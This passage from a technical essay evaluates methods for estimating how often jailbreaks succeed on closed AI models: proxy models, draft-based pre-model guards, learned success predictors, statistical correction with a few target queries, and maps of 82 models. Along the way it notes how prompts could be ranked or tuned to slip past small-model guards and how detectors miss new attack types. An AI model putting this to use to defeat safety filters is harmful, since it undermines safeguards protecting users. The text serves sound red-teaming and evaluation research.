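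Outsiders also have difficulty checking the proxy on the subjects where a filter failure would matter most. When a filter stops a request before the model responds, nobody outside the company learns what the model would have written. This happened to 794 requests in Jordan's test of Opus 5. The other 6,870 don't represent them, because the blocked requests weren't a random sample. A tester who drops the blocked requests will compare the proxy and the model mainly on prompts that the filter classified as safe.

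The provider can run the same test with its filters off. Anthropic did this for the cyber evaluations of Mythos 5.1 because it considered the underlying model's ability most relevant to its risk assessment. If a provider publishes jailbreak results measured without filters, they are better evidence about the model than anything measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Otherwise, a proxy may be the only evidence available, and the tester should report the proxy's ASR as a rough estimate for the closed model without its filters.

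## Small models as predictors of a larger model's response

Outsiders can't see how a closed model would respond without its filters, but they could try to predict its response to each prompt with a small model. Researchers have tried two methods. In the first, a small model answers the prompt first and a classifier checks its answers for harm. This requires no queries to the target model. In the second, researchers fine-tune a small model on the target's past responses so that it can estimate the probability that a new prompt will get harmful help. This can take tens of thousands of queries.

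### Draft answers as a warning

A guard, or filter, that reads only the prompt is fast but can miss a well-disguised request. A guard that also reads the target's response has more information but must wait for it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a very small model writes several answers to the prompt, called drafts, and the guard reads the prompt together with each draft. If enough drafts look unsafe, the target never receives the prompt.

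The idea depends on jailbreaks transferring from large models to small ones, so the researchers tested that first. They used three automated methods to write 30,000 prompts for 50 harmful requests, aimed at Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Phi-3-medium. They then collected 4.23 million responses from six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. The prompts are less varied than they might appear, because the researchers kept intermediate versions from the searches. Each of the 450 searches (50 requests, three methods and three models) supplied about 67 prompts on average, many of them presumably near-copies.

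Transfer rates varied with the search method and the subject of the prompts. Prompts from a search guided by the large model's internal gradients had transfer rates as high as 88%. Prompts from an evolutionary search reached 53% at best, and most of their rates were below 20%. When the prompts were about violence, those written for Llama or Phi-3 transferred to the two most susceptible small models at rates of 70% to 90%, while those written for Qwen often stayed below 20%. Some of the low rates may be due to prompts that never worked on the large model, because the paper's formula counts only prompts that work on both models but divides by all the requests.

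A warning only requires that drafts written for malicious prompts look unsafe more often than drafts written for harmless ones, so it can work without reliable transfer. Cai and colleagues drew 20 drafts per prompt from each small model and plotted the share that the guard labelled unsafe. Nearly all the shares were at or very close to zero for harmless prompts, while those for malicious prompts were spread between zero and one, with some still at zero.

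In the main tests, the safeguard blocked a prompt if more than 15% of its 20 drafts looked unsafe, which means at least four. If the drafts were independent, the chance of a block would depend on the chance that any one draft looks unsafe:

| Chance that one draft looks unsafe | At least 1 of 20 looks unsafe | At least 4 of 20 look unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 18% | 0.004% |
| **10%** | 88% | 13% |
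| **20%** | 99% | 59% |
| **40%** | Nearly 100% | 98% |

A malicious prompt that produces an unsafe draft one time in five would usually seem harmless after one draft, but the four-draft rule blocks it more often than not. The rule almost never blocks a harmless prompt whose drafts each have a 1% chance of being unsafe. Blocking after a single unsafe draft would catch more jailbreaks, but it would also block 18% of such harmless prompts. Cai and colleagues call any share of unsafe drafts above zero a strong sign of malice, but in their tests this stricter rule wrongly blocked more harmless prompts as the number of drafts rose.

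The small model searches for several likely continuations of one prompt, so its drafts tend to resemble each other. Twenty of them therefore contain less information than the twenty independent drafts the table assumes. Taking more drafts made little difference to how many jailbreaks the safeguard missed, except under the one-draft rule.

### How many jailbreaks the safeguard caught

Cai and colleagues tested a safeguard that uses Llama Guard 2 and draft responses from a small model. They compared it with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, and with Llama Guard 2 reading both the prompt and the target model's response. With drafts from OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, the safeguard missed on average 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the prompt-only guard and 17.38% fewer than the guard that also read the response. The standard deviations were 32.92% and 44.65%, respectively.

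The 32.4% figure is the average of a 57% reduction for the gradient-based prompts and a 7.74% reduction for the evolutionary ones. It leaves out the third method, in which a language model refines the prompt. The paper doesn't say whether these reductions are in percentage points or are proportions of the original miss rate. For example, the prompt-only guard missed 28.4% of the evolutionary prompts written for Llama. A reduction of 7.74 percentage points would lower that to 20.7%, while a proportional reduction would lower it to 26.2%.

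The comparison with the guard that reads responses is even weaker. If the 17.38% gain is an average over six combinations of three targets and two methods, its standard error is about 18 points, so the true average gain could easily be zero.

The study's method of counting misses also penalizes a guard that reads the response. Any attack prompt that a guard lets through counts as a miss, even if the target refuses it. Suppose 40 of 100 attack prompts work on the target. A response-reading guard flags 38 of the 40 harmful answers and correctly passes the 60 refusals, so its miss rate is 62%. A draft-based guard blocks 30 of the 40 prompts that would have worked and 30 of the 60 that wouldn't, so its miss rate is 40%. The draft-based guard has the lower miss rate even though it lets through ten harmful answers, compared with two for the response-reading guard.

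The safeguard's speed is less in doubt. It rejected malicious prompts in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the guard that reads responses took up to 334 seconds because it had to wait for the large model to respond.

Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98%, the same as for the prompt-only guard. These prompts were ordinary tasks in writing, reasoning and general knowledge. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in *FalseReject*, would have been a much harder test. In the appendix, accuracy is 95% at a threshold of 20%. This is hard to reconcile with 98% at 15%, because raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms.

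Ordinary users' prompts may also set off more false alarms than a curated test set does. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations. One detector's threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on curated instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, the same threshold gave 11.6% to 27.2% across four models, with the lowest rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the draft-based safeguard's false alarms rose by the same factors, its 2% rate would become 5% to 11%. The safeguard is a different kind of detector, so these results are only a reason to test it on real traffic.

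### What an unsafe draft can show

OPT-125M is a pretrained model with no safety training, so if its draft is harmful, the prompt has probably steered it towards a harmful subject. That is useful to a guard, but the draft can't show whether the prompt would overcome the target's safety training, because OPT-125M has none. The same harmful request without a disguise might produce an equally unsafe draft, even though an aligned target would refuse the request.

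The safeguard also treats a refusal by the small model as a sign of a harmful prompt, so refusals and harmful answers both count towards blocking it. This makes sense for a filter, but it means that a block can't be read as a prediction that the jailbreak will work. In an ordinary proxy test, a harmful answer would predict success and a refusal would predict failure.

Suppose the safeguard blocks 900 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the target's ASR on the whole set is 12%. Even if the safeguard blocks all 120 prompts that succeed on the target, a blocked prompt has only a 13.3% chance of working, barely more than the 12% for any prompt in the set. Using the safeguard's 90% block rate as an estimate of the target's ASR would overestimate it by a factor of 7.5.

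For the final tests, Cai and colleagues chose OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, two models to which jailbreaks transferred readily. A tester estimating an ASR wants a proxy that resists about as many prompts as the target does, so a good source of drafts is likely to be unsuitable.

It isn't clear how much the drafts contribute. In one published example, a disguised request concerns a bot that spreads hate speech, and OPT-125M replies with a confused remark about how often the bot would try to kill it. The paper presents this reply as unsafe, although it wouldn't help anyone build such a bot. The guard sees the prompt along with the draft, so it may sometimes be reacting to the prompt. Pairing every prompt with the same bland answer would show how often the guard flags the prompt without any help from the draft, but the paper reports no such test.

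Safe drafts are weak evidence that a prompt is harmless. A model with 125 million parameters may not understand a disguised request that a large target would follow. Someone could also tune prompts to get safe drafts from the small model and a harmful response from the target. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test it.

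### Training a predictor on the target's responses

A model with no safety training can't imitate an aligned target's refusals unless someone teaches it which prompts the target refuses. An early attempt at this used ordinary text classifiers. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sent ChatGPT 10,000 questions from Quora and used a separate classifier to label each response as an answer or a refusal. They then trained models to predict the label from the question alone. The best predictor was right 76% of the time on 985 hand-labelled questions.

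Reuter and Schulze's best language model predicted whether ChatGPT would answer a question with 76% accuracy, only modestly better than simpler methods. The test questions came from a set of 400 sincere and 600 insincere ones, and ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. Always predicting an answer would therefore have been right about 69% of the time. A simple model based on words and short phrases reached 74%, two points below the best model. Reuter and Schulze also point out that ChatGPT's randomness limits any such predictor, and they suggest predicting the probability of a refusal instead of a yes or a no.

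In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025; not the *FalseReject* team) used a small model to predict how models respond to jailbreaks. They took 80 harmful requests from public benchmarks and wrote 75 versions of each, all using one general type of jailbreak. They sent every version 20 times to each of GPT-4o-mini, a Qwen model and Llama-3-8B. The predictor was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of answering the prompt.

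To train a model to predict a probability, researchers commonly use a penalty called binary cross-entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of a harmful response, and *y* is 1 if the target gave one and 0 if it didn't, then

loss = −[*y* × log(*p*) + (1 − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is small when the predictor gives a high probability to what happened, and very large when it gives that outcome a probability near zero. If a prompt works in 3 of 20 attempts, predicting the observed rate of 0.15 every time gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.42. Predicting 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69, and predicting 0.01 gives 0.70, because each of the three successes adds a large loss. Training on individual successes and failures can therefore teach a model to predict rates, but only for prompts like those in the training data.

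### Why order is easier to predict than rates

Zhang and colleagues report that predicting success rates directly was only about 60% accurate, which they attribute to differences between subjects. Every version of one request might succeed less than 10% of the time, while versions of another succeed more than half the time. For a new request, a predictor has to estimate how strict the target model is on that subject before it can estimate the effect of the wording.

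Comparing two versions of the same request removes this problem. Suppose the log-odds of success are the sum of one number for the request and another for the wording:

log-odds of success = request effect + wording effect

The request effect is the same for both wordings, so taking the difference between them cancels it out. If two wordings succeed 60% and 80% of the time on a request that the target often answers, they would succeed about 5% and 12% of the time on one that it usually refuses. The second wording is stronger both times despite the very different rates, and a predictor could learn that without any information about either request's subject.

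Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the predictor pairs of prompts for the same request and trained it to output the probability that the first had the higher ASR. The loss is still binary cross-entropy, but *y* now indicates which prompt had the higher ASR. They trained on 60 of the requests and kept 20 for testing, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Familiar prompts in new pairs | New prompts, familiar requests | New requests |
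|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 99.3% | 83.4% | 79.0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 99.6% | 83.1% | 69.2% |
| **Qwen** | 99.3% | 84.3% | 73.5% |

The first column mostly measures memory, because a predictor that has learned that prompt A beats B and B beats C can infer that A beats C. The last column is the fairest test of whether the predictor has learned something about the target that applies to new requests. Accuracy there was highest for Llama-3-8B, possibly because the predictor started as a copy of that model. This is hard to judge with only three targets, and Llama had no advantage on new prompts for familiar requests.

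These accuracies may be too optimistic for pairs in general. The researchers dropped pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, so if they filtered the test pairs the same way, the test excluded the closest comparisons. On the other hand, with 20 responses per prompt, the measured difference between two prompts that each succeed about half the time has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Some pairs must therefore be labeled in the wrong order, and even a perfect predictor would be scored as wrong on them.

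How researchers label responses also affects what the predictor learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict which prompt more often got a long response instead of a short refusal, accuracy on new requests rose to 79% for Qwen and 91% for the other two targets. They counted any response over 300 characters as long. But a target that gives safe partial answers would often write more than that, so length would be a poor guide to harm. For the ASR labels, a judge model read each long response three times, and one "unsafe" verdict was enough to count it as a success. If the judge wrongly flags a safe response 5% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, 14% of the safe long responses would count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge could move an attack's ASR from nearly 100% to almost zero, so predictors trained on two judges' labels could learn almost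 opposite things about the same responses.

To put all the versions of a request in order, Zhang and colleagues used a standard model for paired comparisons, which gives each prompt a score:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Only differences between scores matter, so the scores rank the prompts but don't give an attack success rate (ASR). A defender can use the ranking to choose which prompts to check first, and an attacker can use it to choose which ones to send.

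Training the predictor requires 90,000 responses from each target (60 requests, 75 versions of each request, and 20 responses to each version), which makes the method unattractive to someone who wants a proxy in order to avoid querying the target. A tester who has those responses already knows the target's ASR on the training prompts very precisely and needs the predictor only for new prompts.

Training such a predictor for a well-protected target would be even harder. Because average success rates in this study were between 41% and 69%, many pairs of prompts differed by 20 points or more. No pair would differ by that much on a target where every prompt works 1% or 2% of the time. Reliably telling a prompt that works 1% of the time from one that works 2% of the time would take around 2,300 responses to each.

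### Jailbreak types missing from the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested their predictor on new requests but used the same type of jailbreak in training and testing, and they acknowledge that other types remain untested. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) test other types in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes, like the one in Anthropic's production filter, to predict from the prompt alone whether each attempt would work.

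The probes did well when the training data included every attack type. The researchers balanced the data so that half the attempts succeeded, which means random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. The ranges below cover three probe designs.

| | Accuracy on known attack types | Average accuracy when one type was left out |
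|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-8B** | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| **Gemma-7B** | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | At least 70% | 41–51% |

The right-hand averages apparently include one probe trained on every type, so they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. For Qwen, the probes were on average no better than chance. The exception was Ministral, which the paper describes as having had no safety fine-tuning. If the lack of safety fine-tuning explains the difference, learned predictors may be least reliable on new attacks against the safety-trained models that testers care about most, though one model is weak evidence.

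Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. Their results would fit that, but low accuracy can come either from ranking prompts badly or from giving probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Each left-out test has 300 prompts, one for each request, so it seems to include every prompt of that type, whatever its success rate. Suppose a new type works on 35% of prompts, and a predictor gives every success a probability of 0.9 and every failure 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, it predicts that every prompt will succeed, so its accuracy is only 35%, even though it ranks the prompts perfectly and has an AUROC of 1. Accuracy below 50% therefore shows that the probes would have given wrong ASRs for some new attack types, but it doesn't show that they had lost all ability to rank the prompts within those types.

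These probes read the activations of the model whose behavior they predict, which only the provider can do for a closed model. A predictor like Zhang and colleagues' uses only the prompt text. Having less information is unlikely to make it better at handling unfamiliar attacks, but its larger size and much denser training data might. Neither study compares the two approaches.

The labels are uncertain here too. Kirch and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to decide which attempts worked, and found it agreed well with human judgments. But when Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses the same classifier had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. The attacks and models differed, so both findings may be right. A probe trained on HarmBench labels would predict what that classifier flags, which in some collections may be mostly harmless text.

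Predictors can also perform worse on new datasets even when the attack type is familiar. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the easier task of telling malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

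The datasets explain much of this. Many contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source, perhaps from the formatting. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The tests by Cai and colleagues have a similar weakness, since all their harmless prompts came from one benchmark of everyday tasks and all their malicious ones from automated searches. Their small models weren't trained on either set, so they couldn't learn the difference, but the researchers chose a threshold that suited these two very distinct groups.

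A detector can have a high AUROC on a new attack type and still miss almost all of those jailbreaks. In experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.918 for one type of jailbreak but caught only 0.2% of those prompts at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. This can happen if, for example, every jailbreak prompt scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceed would miss every jailbreak.

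The detector scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of harmless and malicious examples, so the researchers replaced some of the malicious examples with prompts resembling the type it had missed. Detection of that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A predictor of jailbreak success might need a similar update whenever a new type of attack appears. For a closed target, getting the new examples would require sending such prompts to the target and recording how it responds.

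## Correcting the estimate with a few queries to the target

A tester who can't send the target enough queries to train a predictor can still correct the proxy's ASR with a few hundred, provided they choose the prompts at random.

Suppose 10,000 prompts from some collection have an ASR of 30% on the proxy. The tester draws another 200 at random from the same collection and sends each one to both models. Of these, 58 work on the proxy (29%) and 26 work on the target (13%). The target's rate on the shared sample is 16 points lower, so the tester subtracts 16 points from 30% and estimates the target's ASR at 14%. In general,

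corrected ASR = proxy ASR on many prompts + average of (target result − proxy result) on the shared sample

where a result is 1 if the prompt works and 0 if it doesn't.

The correction cancels the proxy's errors on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the true rates were 30% for the proxy and 12% for the target, so the average difference is −18 points, and adding it to the proxy's 30% gives 12%. A proxy with an ASR of 80% would have an average difference of −68 points and lead to the same 12%. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that in a closely related method, a poor predictor may make the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it.

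Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and use it when they have a cheap, rough measurement for many cases and an expensive, reliable one for a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to predictions from machine-learning models and to quantities other than averages. The method needs no assumption about how accurate the predictions are, but its basic form assumes that both sets of cases come from the same population and that nobody used the shared sample to build the predictor. For jailbreaks, the proxy's result on a prompt serves as the prediction of the target's result.

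### Weighting the proxy

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If *n* prompts go to both models and *N* others go only to the proxy, then

variance of the corrected ASR = variance of (target result − proxy result) / *n* + variance of the proxy result / *N*

With the rates from the 1,000-prompt example, the difference is −1 for the 20% of prompts that work only on the proxy, +1 for the 2% that work only on the target, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.188. The variance of the proxy result is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. With 200 shared prompts and 10,000 on the proxy alone, the standard error is

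√(0.188/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

If the tester ignores the proxy and reports only the target's ASR on the 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise than this, even though the proxy is quite good at identifying prompts that work on the target. The proxy also succeeds on many prompts that fail on the target, and these disagreements add more noise than the 10,000 proxy results remove. At these rates, the correction would increase the standard error even if the proxy succeeded on every prompt that works on the target.

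The remedy is to trust the proxy only partly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the proxy's contribution by a weight, λ:

corrected ASR = target ASR on the shared sample + λ × (proxy ASR on many prompts − proxy ASR on the shared sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first version of the correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = covariance of the two results / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the proxy result]

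The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. For results of 0 or 1, it is the share of prompts that work on both models minus the share that would do so by chance. Here that is 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.064, so the weight is 0.064 / (1.02 × 0.21), or about 0.30. On the proxy, 29% of the 200 sampled prompts worked, compared with 30% in the large run, which suggests that the sample was slightly too hard. The tester raises the target's 13% by 0.30 × 1 percentage point, to 13.3%.

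| | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Target alone** | 2.3 points | ±4.5 points |
| **Unweighted correction** | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| **Weighted correction** | 2.1 points | ±4.1 points |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimated how often deforestation had occurred across 1,596 regions of the Amazon, using a classifier's predictions and a smaller number of confirmed observations. When the confirmed sample was large and few other regions remained, the unweighted correction did worse than the confirmed observations alone, and the weighted correction did better than both. When they estimated the share of spiral galaxies in a survey of 1.36 million galaxies, the classifier was so accurate that the two corrections gave nearly identical results. Using one company's chat model to predict how often jailbreaks succeed on another's is probably much closer to the deforestation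 case.

Testers don't know the best weight in advance, but they can estimate it from the shared sample, as the package ppi_py does by default. In large samples, the weighted estimate is then at least as precise as the target's results alone. This guarantee is less reassuring for a well-protected target, because at an ASR of 2%, 200 queries produce only about four successes, and the estimated weight depends on how those four prompts happened to do on the proxy.

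### Why the saving is so small

The proxy in the example catches 83% of the prompts that jailbreak the target, yet the weighted correction saves only about 18% of the target queries. A tester who uses it needs about 164 queries to match the precision of 200 without it. The saving depends on the correlation between the two models' results:

share of queries saved = correlation² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

The correlation here is 0.43, and its square is 0.18. The division makes little difference when the proxy run is much larger than the shared sample.

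If a prompt fails on the proxy, the tester can be nearly certain it will fail on the target, where it has only a 3% chance of working, but a prompt that works on the proxy has a 33% chance, which leaves the tester very unsure. The variance of the target's result is 0.028 for prompts that fail on the proxy and 0.222 for those that work. The average over all prompts is 0.086, compared with 0.106 for a tester who hasn't seen the proxy's result. About 82% of the uncertainty therefore remains, and only queries to the target can reduce it.

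To save half the queries, a proxy would need a correlation of about 0.71 with the target, since 0.71² is 0.50. A proxy could reach that while catching fewer of the target's jailbreaks. Suppose another proxy has the same 12% ASR as the target, and 89 of the 120 prompts that work on it also work on the target. It catches only 74% of the prompts that jailbreak the target, but it has 31 false alarms instead of 200, and its correlation with the target is 0.71.

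A gap between the proxy's and the target's attack success rates (ASRs) limits how many queries the correction can save, no matter how well the proxy ranks the prompts. Suppose the proxy's ASR is 30% and the target's is 12%. Even if all 120 prompts that succeed on the target also succeed on the proxy, the correction saves at most 32% of the queries. If the target's ASR were 2%, it would save at most 5%. The correction therefore helps least on targets where jailbreaks rarely succeed, which are the targets where testers would most like help.

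The tester may be able to raise the correlation by using the average score of ten proxy responses to each prompt instead of a single success or failure. This average is similar to the jailbreak strength that Angell and colleagues measured, and it requires no extra target queries. But the target's randomness limits how high the correlation can go. If a fifth of the prompts each work on the target 60% of the time and the rest never do, the target's ASR is 12%. Even a predictor equal to each prompt's exact success probability would then have a correlation of only 0.74 with single responses, and would save about 55% of the queries.

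### Sending the target only what worked on the proxy

Using all 200 queries on prompts that already worked on the proxy ruins the correction. Those prompts are the most likely to work on the target, so the choice makes sense for someone looking for a working jailbreak.

In the example, a third of the prompts that work on the proxy also work on the target. If the tester sends the target 200 prompts that all worked on the proxy, about 67 would succeed, and the tester would estimate the target ASR at 33%, nearly three times the true rate. With the unweighted correction, the average difference between target and proxy is 33 − 100 = −67 points, so the corrected ASR is 30 − 67 = −37%, which is impossible. With the weighted correction, the estimate goes back to 33%, because the proxy's result never varies within the sample and so the estimated covariance and the weight are both zero.

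The tester could multiply the two rates instead, since 30% of prompts work on the proxy and a third of those work on the target. The result, 10%, is a fair estimate of the share of prompts that work on both models. The missing two points are the prompts that work only on the target. More queries of this kind would not reveal them, because the tester never sends the target any of the 70% of prompts that fail on the proxy. These queries are consistent with a target ASR anywhere from 10% to 80%. Prompts that the tester tuned on the proxy cause the same problem, in addition to the selection effect described earlier.

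The tester can still favour the proxy's successes, as long as some of its failures go to the target too and the calculation allows for the unequal chances of selection. Say that 100 queries go to prompts drawn at random from the proxy's successes and 100 to prompts drawn from its failures. If 33 of the first group and 3 of the second work on the target, then

target ASR = 0.30 × 33% + 0.70 × 3% = 12%

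This estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points and saves around 36% of the queries, twice as much as the weighted correction. The proxy is more useful here for choosing what to query than for adjusting the result afterwards. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) reports something similar for a medical dataset and a deliberately poor predictor. A correction based on uniform sampling could do worse than ignoring the predictor, while a method that also used the predictor to choose which cases to measure remained reasonably robust.

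### Several models in place of one proxy

The correction can use any prediction in place of the proxy's, including one based on many models. A prompt that works on nine out of ten open models probably has a better chance of working on the target than one that works only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tried this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), using 19 capability benchmarks with results from at least 84 models on each. They didn't study jailbreaks, but the statistical problem is the same. They treated some models as sources, with known results on every question, and used only 50 questions for each target. They then compared 11 ways of estimating the target's average score. One predicted the target's result on each question from the sources' results, then corrected the average prediction in much the same way as above.

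When the sources and targets came from the same pool of models, this corrected estimate had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a plain average over 50 random questions. Some uncorrected methods had errors as low as 2.7 points. But when the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%, the best uncorrected method's error rose to 12.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected estimate and 4.6 for the plain average. With 200 questions, the corrected estimate's advantage over the plain average nearly disappeared in this harder setting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also tested targets stronger than the sources and found that plain random sampling beat every method except the corrected one.

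The harder setting is the realistic one for someone with old open models and a new closed target. In that setting, an uncorrected prediction from other models can be much worse than no prediction. Correcting it makes it fairly safe, but it still doesn't help much.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that a plain random sample twice as large beats every other method. Their averages don't fully support this when the models are similar, since the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, no better than the corrected estimate with 50. For the stronger targets, however, doubling the sample was clearly better, with an error of 3.1 points against 4.0 for the corrected estimate. A tester choosing between building a collection of proxy results and buying another 50 target queries should probably buy the queries.

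### Comparing 82 models by their responses

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, applied a similar idea directly to jailbreaks. They sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts were the final messages from multi-turn attacks, sent without the earlier turns. They cover 11 harmful subjects and include 254 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

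Angell and colleagues measured similarity from models' internal representations, which closed services hide. Helm and colleagues need only the responses. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that responses with similar content get similar lists. The distance between models A and B over *m* prompts is

distance = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / *m*]

where d₁ is the distance between the two models' embeddings for the first prompt, and so on. The researchers then place all the models on a map, with eight dimensions instead of two, so that models with similar responses lie close together. They predict a new model's ASR from the known ASRs of others, based on its position. In their first test of the idea, they simply averaged the ASRs of the five nearest models.

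The map is most useful when the tester has very few results from the target. With only one jailbreak prompt, the target's measured ASR is either 0% or 100%, so an estimate based on its neighbours is much better. With fifty, the target's own results are more reliable. The researchers therefore combine the two:

estimated ASR = *w* × target's ASR on the prompts tried + (1 − *w*) × ASR predicted from the map

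Testers choose *w*, the weight given to the target's measured ASR, by checking which value works best on models whose full ASRs they already know. The chosen weight averaged 0.17 with one prompt and 0.84 with fifty. Suppose the map predicts an ASR of 30%. If the tester tries one prompt and it fails, the estimate is 0.17 × 0% + 0.83 × 30% = 25%. If 6 of 50 prompts work, it is 0.84 × 12% + 0.16 × 30% = 15%.

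Unlike the corrected estimate, this one is biased whenever the neighbours predict the target's ASR poorly. If the target's true ASR is 12% and the map predicts 30%, the estimate with fifty prompts will be about three points too high on average. Researchers accept such a bias when it removes a larger amount of random error. This makes the bias worth accepting with five prompts, but it may not be with several hundred.

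### How well the map worked

The researchers tested their methods on the 79 models with complete results. They split these at random into 50 models with known ASRs and 29 to predict, and repeated this 200 times. One task was to find the most susceptible models, defined as those with an ASR in the top quarter.

They scored this task by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. As a tester flags models one by one, from the highest estimated ASR down, recall is the share of the truly susceptible models flagged so far, and precision is the share of flagged models that are truly susceptible. AUPRC is in effect the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25 here because a quarter of the models count as susceptible.

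With fifty prompts, the combined estimate had an AUPRC of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the map alone. Ten prompts gave 0.84. Someone with dozens of models to check could therefore find most of the weak ones with few queries to each. But AUPRC depends only on the ranking, and this task concerns the models that are easiest to jailbreak. A tester with a closed target often wants to know how rarely jailbreaks succeed on a model that is hard to jailbreak.

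The estimates of the ASR itself are less impressive. With five prompts, the best method tested was off by an average of 10.8 points, which makes it of little use for a target with a true ASR of 12%. Compared with using only the target's own results, the combined estimate reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, 2.4 points with ten and only 0.3 points with fifty, when nearly all the accuracy came from the target's own results.

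A much simpler method is to guess that a new model will have the average ASR of other models from the same provider. The combined estimate beat this baseline with five prompts under both of the study's judges, and with a single prompt under one of them, so the responses contain information beyond the provider's name. But the baseline was weak for the half of the 24 providers that had only one model, because it used the average of all the models with known ASRs for those.

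Another competing method estimated a difficulty for each prompt and a general susceptibility for each model, using only records of which prompts had worked on which models. With ten or more prompts, it did better than the map alone. A tester who has other models' results may therefore get much of the benefit without computing embeddings, though combining both approaches with the target's own results gave the lowest errors.

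Positions on a map built from harmless prompts predicted ASRs about as well as positions based on a typical harmful subject. If this holds for newer models, a tester could get a rough first estimate for a closed service without sending it anything harmful. To improve that estimate with the target's own results, the tester would still have to send jailbreaks, with the provider's permission where its terms require it.

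### Limits of the 82-model study

The researchers divided one collection of models at random, so the test models resembled those with known ASRs. But a new closed model with unusual safety training could lie far from everything on the map. For example, three models in the study, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed a separate group with distinctively low ASRs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's measured ASR was zero, and most of its responses were short content-filter blocks. Most of its potential neighbours were in a group of 67 models that behaved quite differently. The benchmark results of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt suggest that a prediction from other models could be badly wrong in such a case.

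The judge affected the ASRs far more than the estimation method did. The average ASR was 51% when Helm and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 23% when a language model judged whether the response gave substantive help. The two judges ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.87), so the rankings are more trustworthy than the rates. The AUPRC of 0.94 comes from the refusal-phrase judge, but the language-model judge gave similar values.

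The system prompt also made a large difference, as it had in Anthropic's tests. Across 100 different system prompts, one small Gemma model's ASR ranged from 22% to 80%.

The method also depends on records that someone must first collect by running all 2,622 prompts on dozens of models, and these records go out of date. The researchers note that providers have already withdrawn some of the versions they tested. All the prompts came from one benchmark, and nobody tuned them to a particular model, so the results provide little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

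### An evaluation protocol

The following steps would give a closed-target estimate that others could check. They assume the tester has already matched conditions on the two models, including the number of attempts and the system prompt as far as possible.

1. Hold back a set of prompts. Nobody should have used them to tune an attack, choose the proxy or set a judge's cutoff. If the collection contains many versions of one request, keep all of them on the same side of the split.

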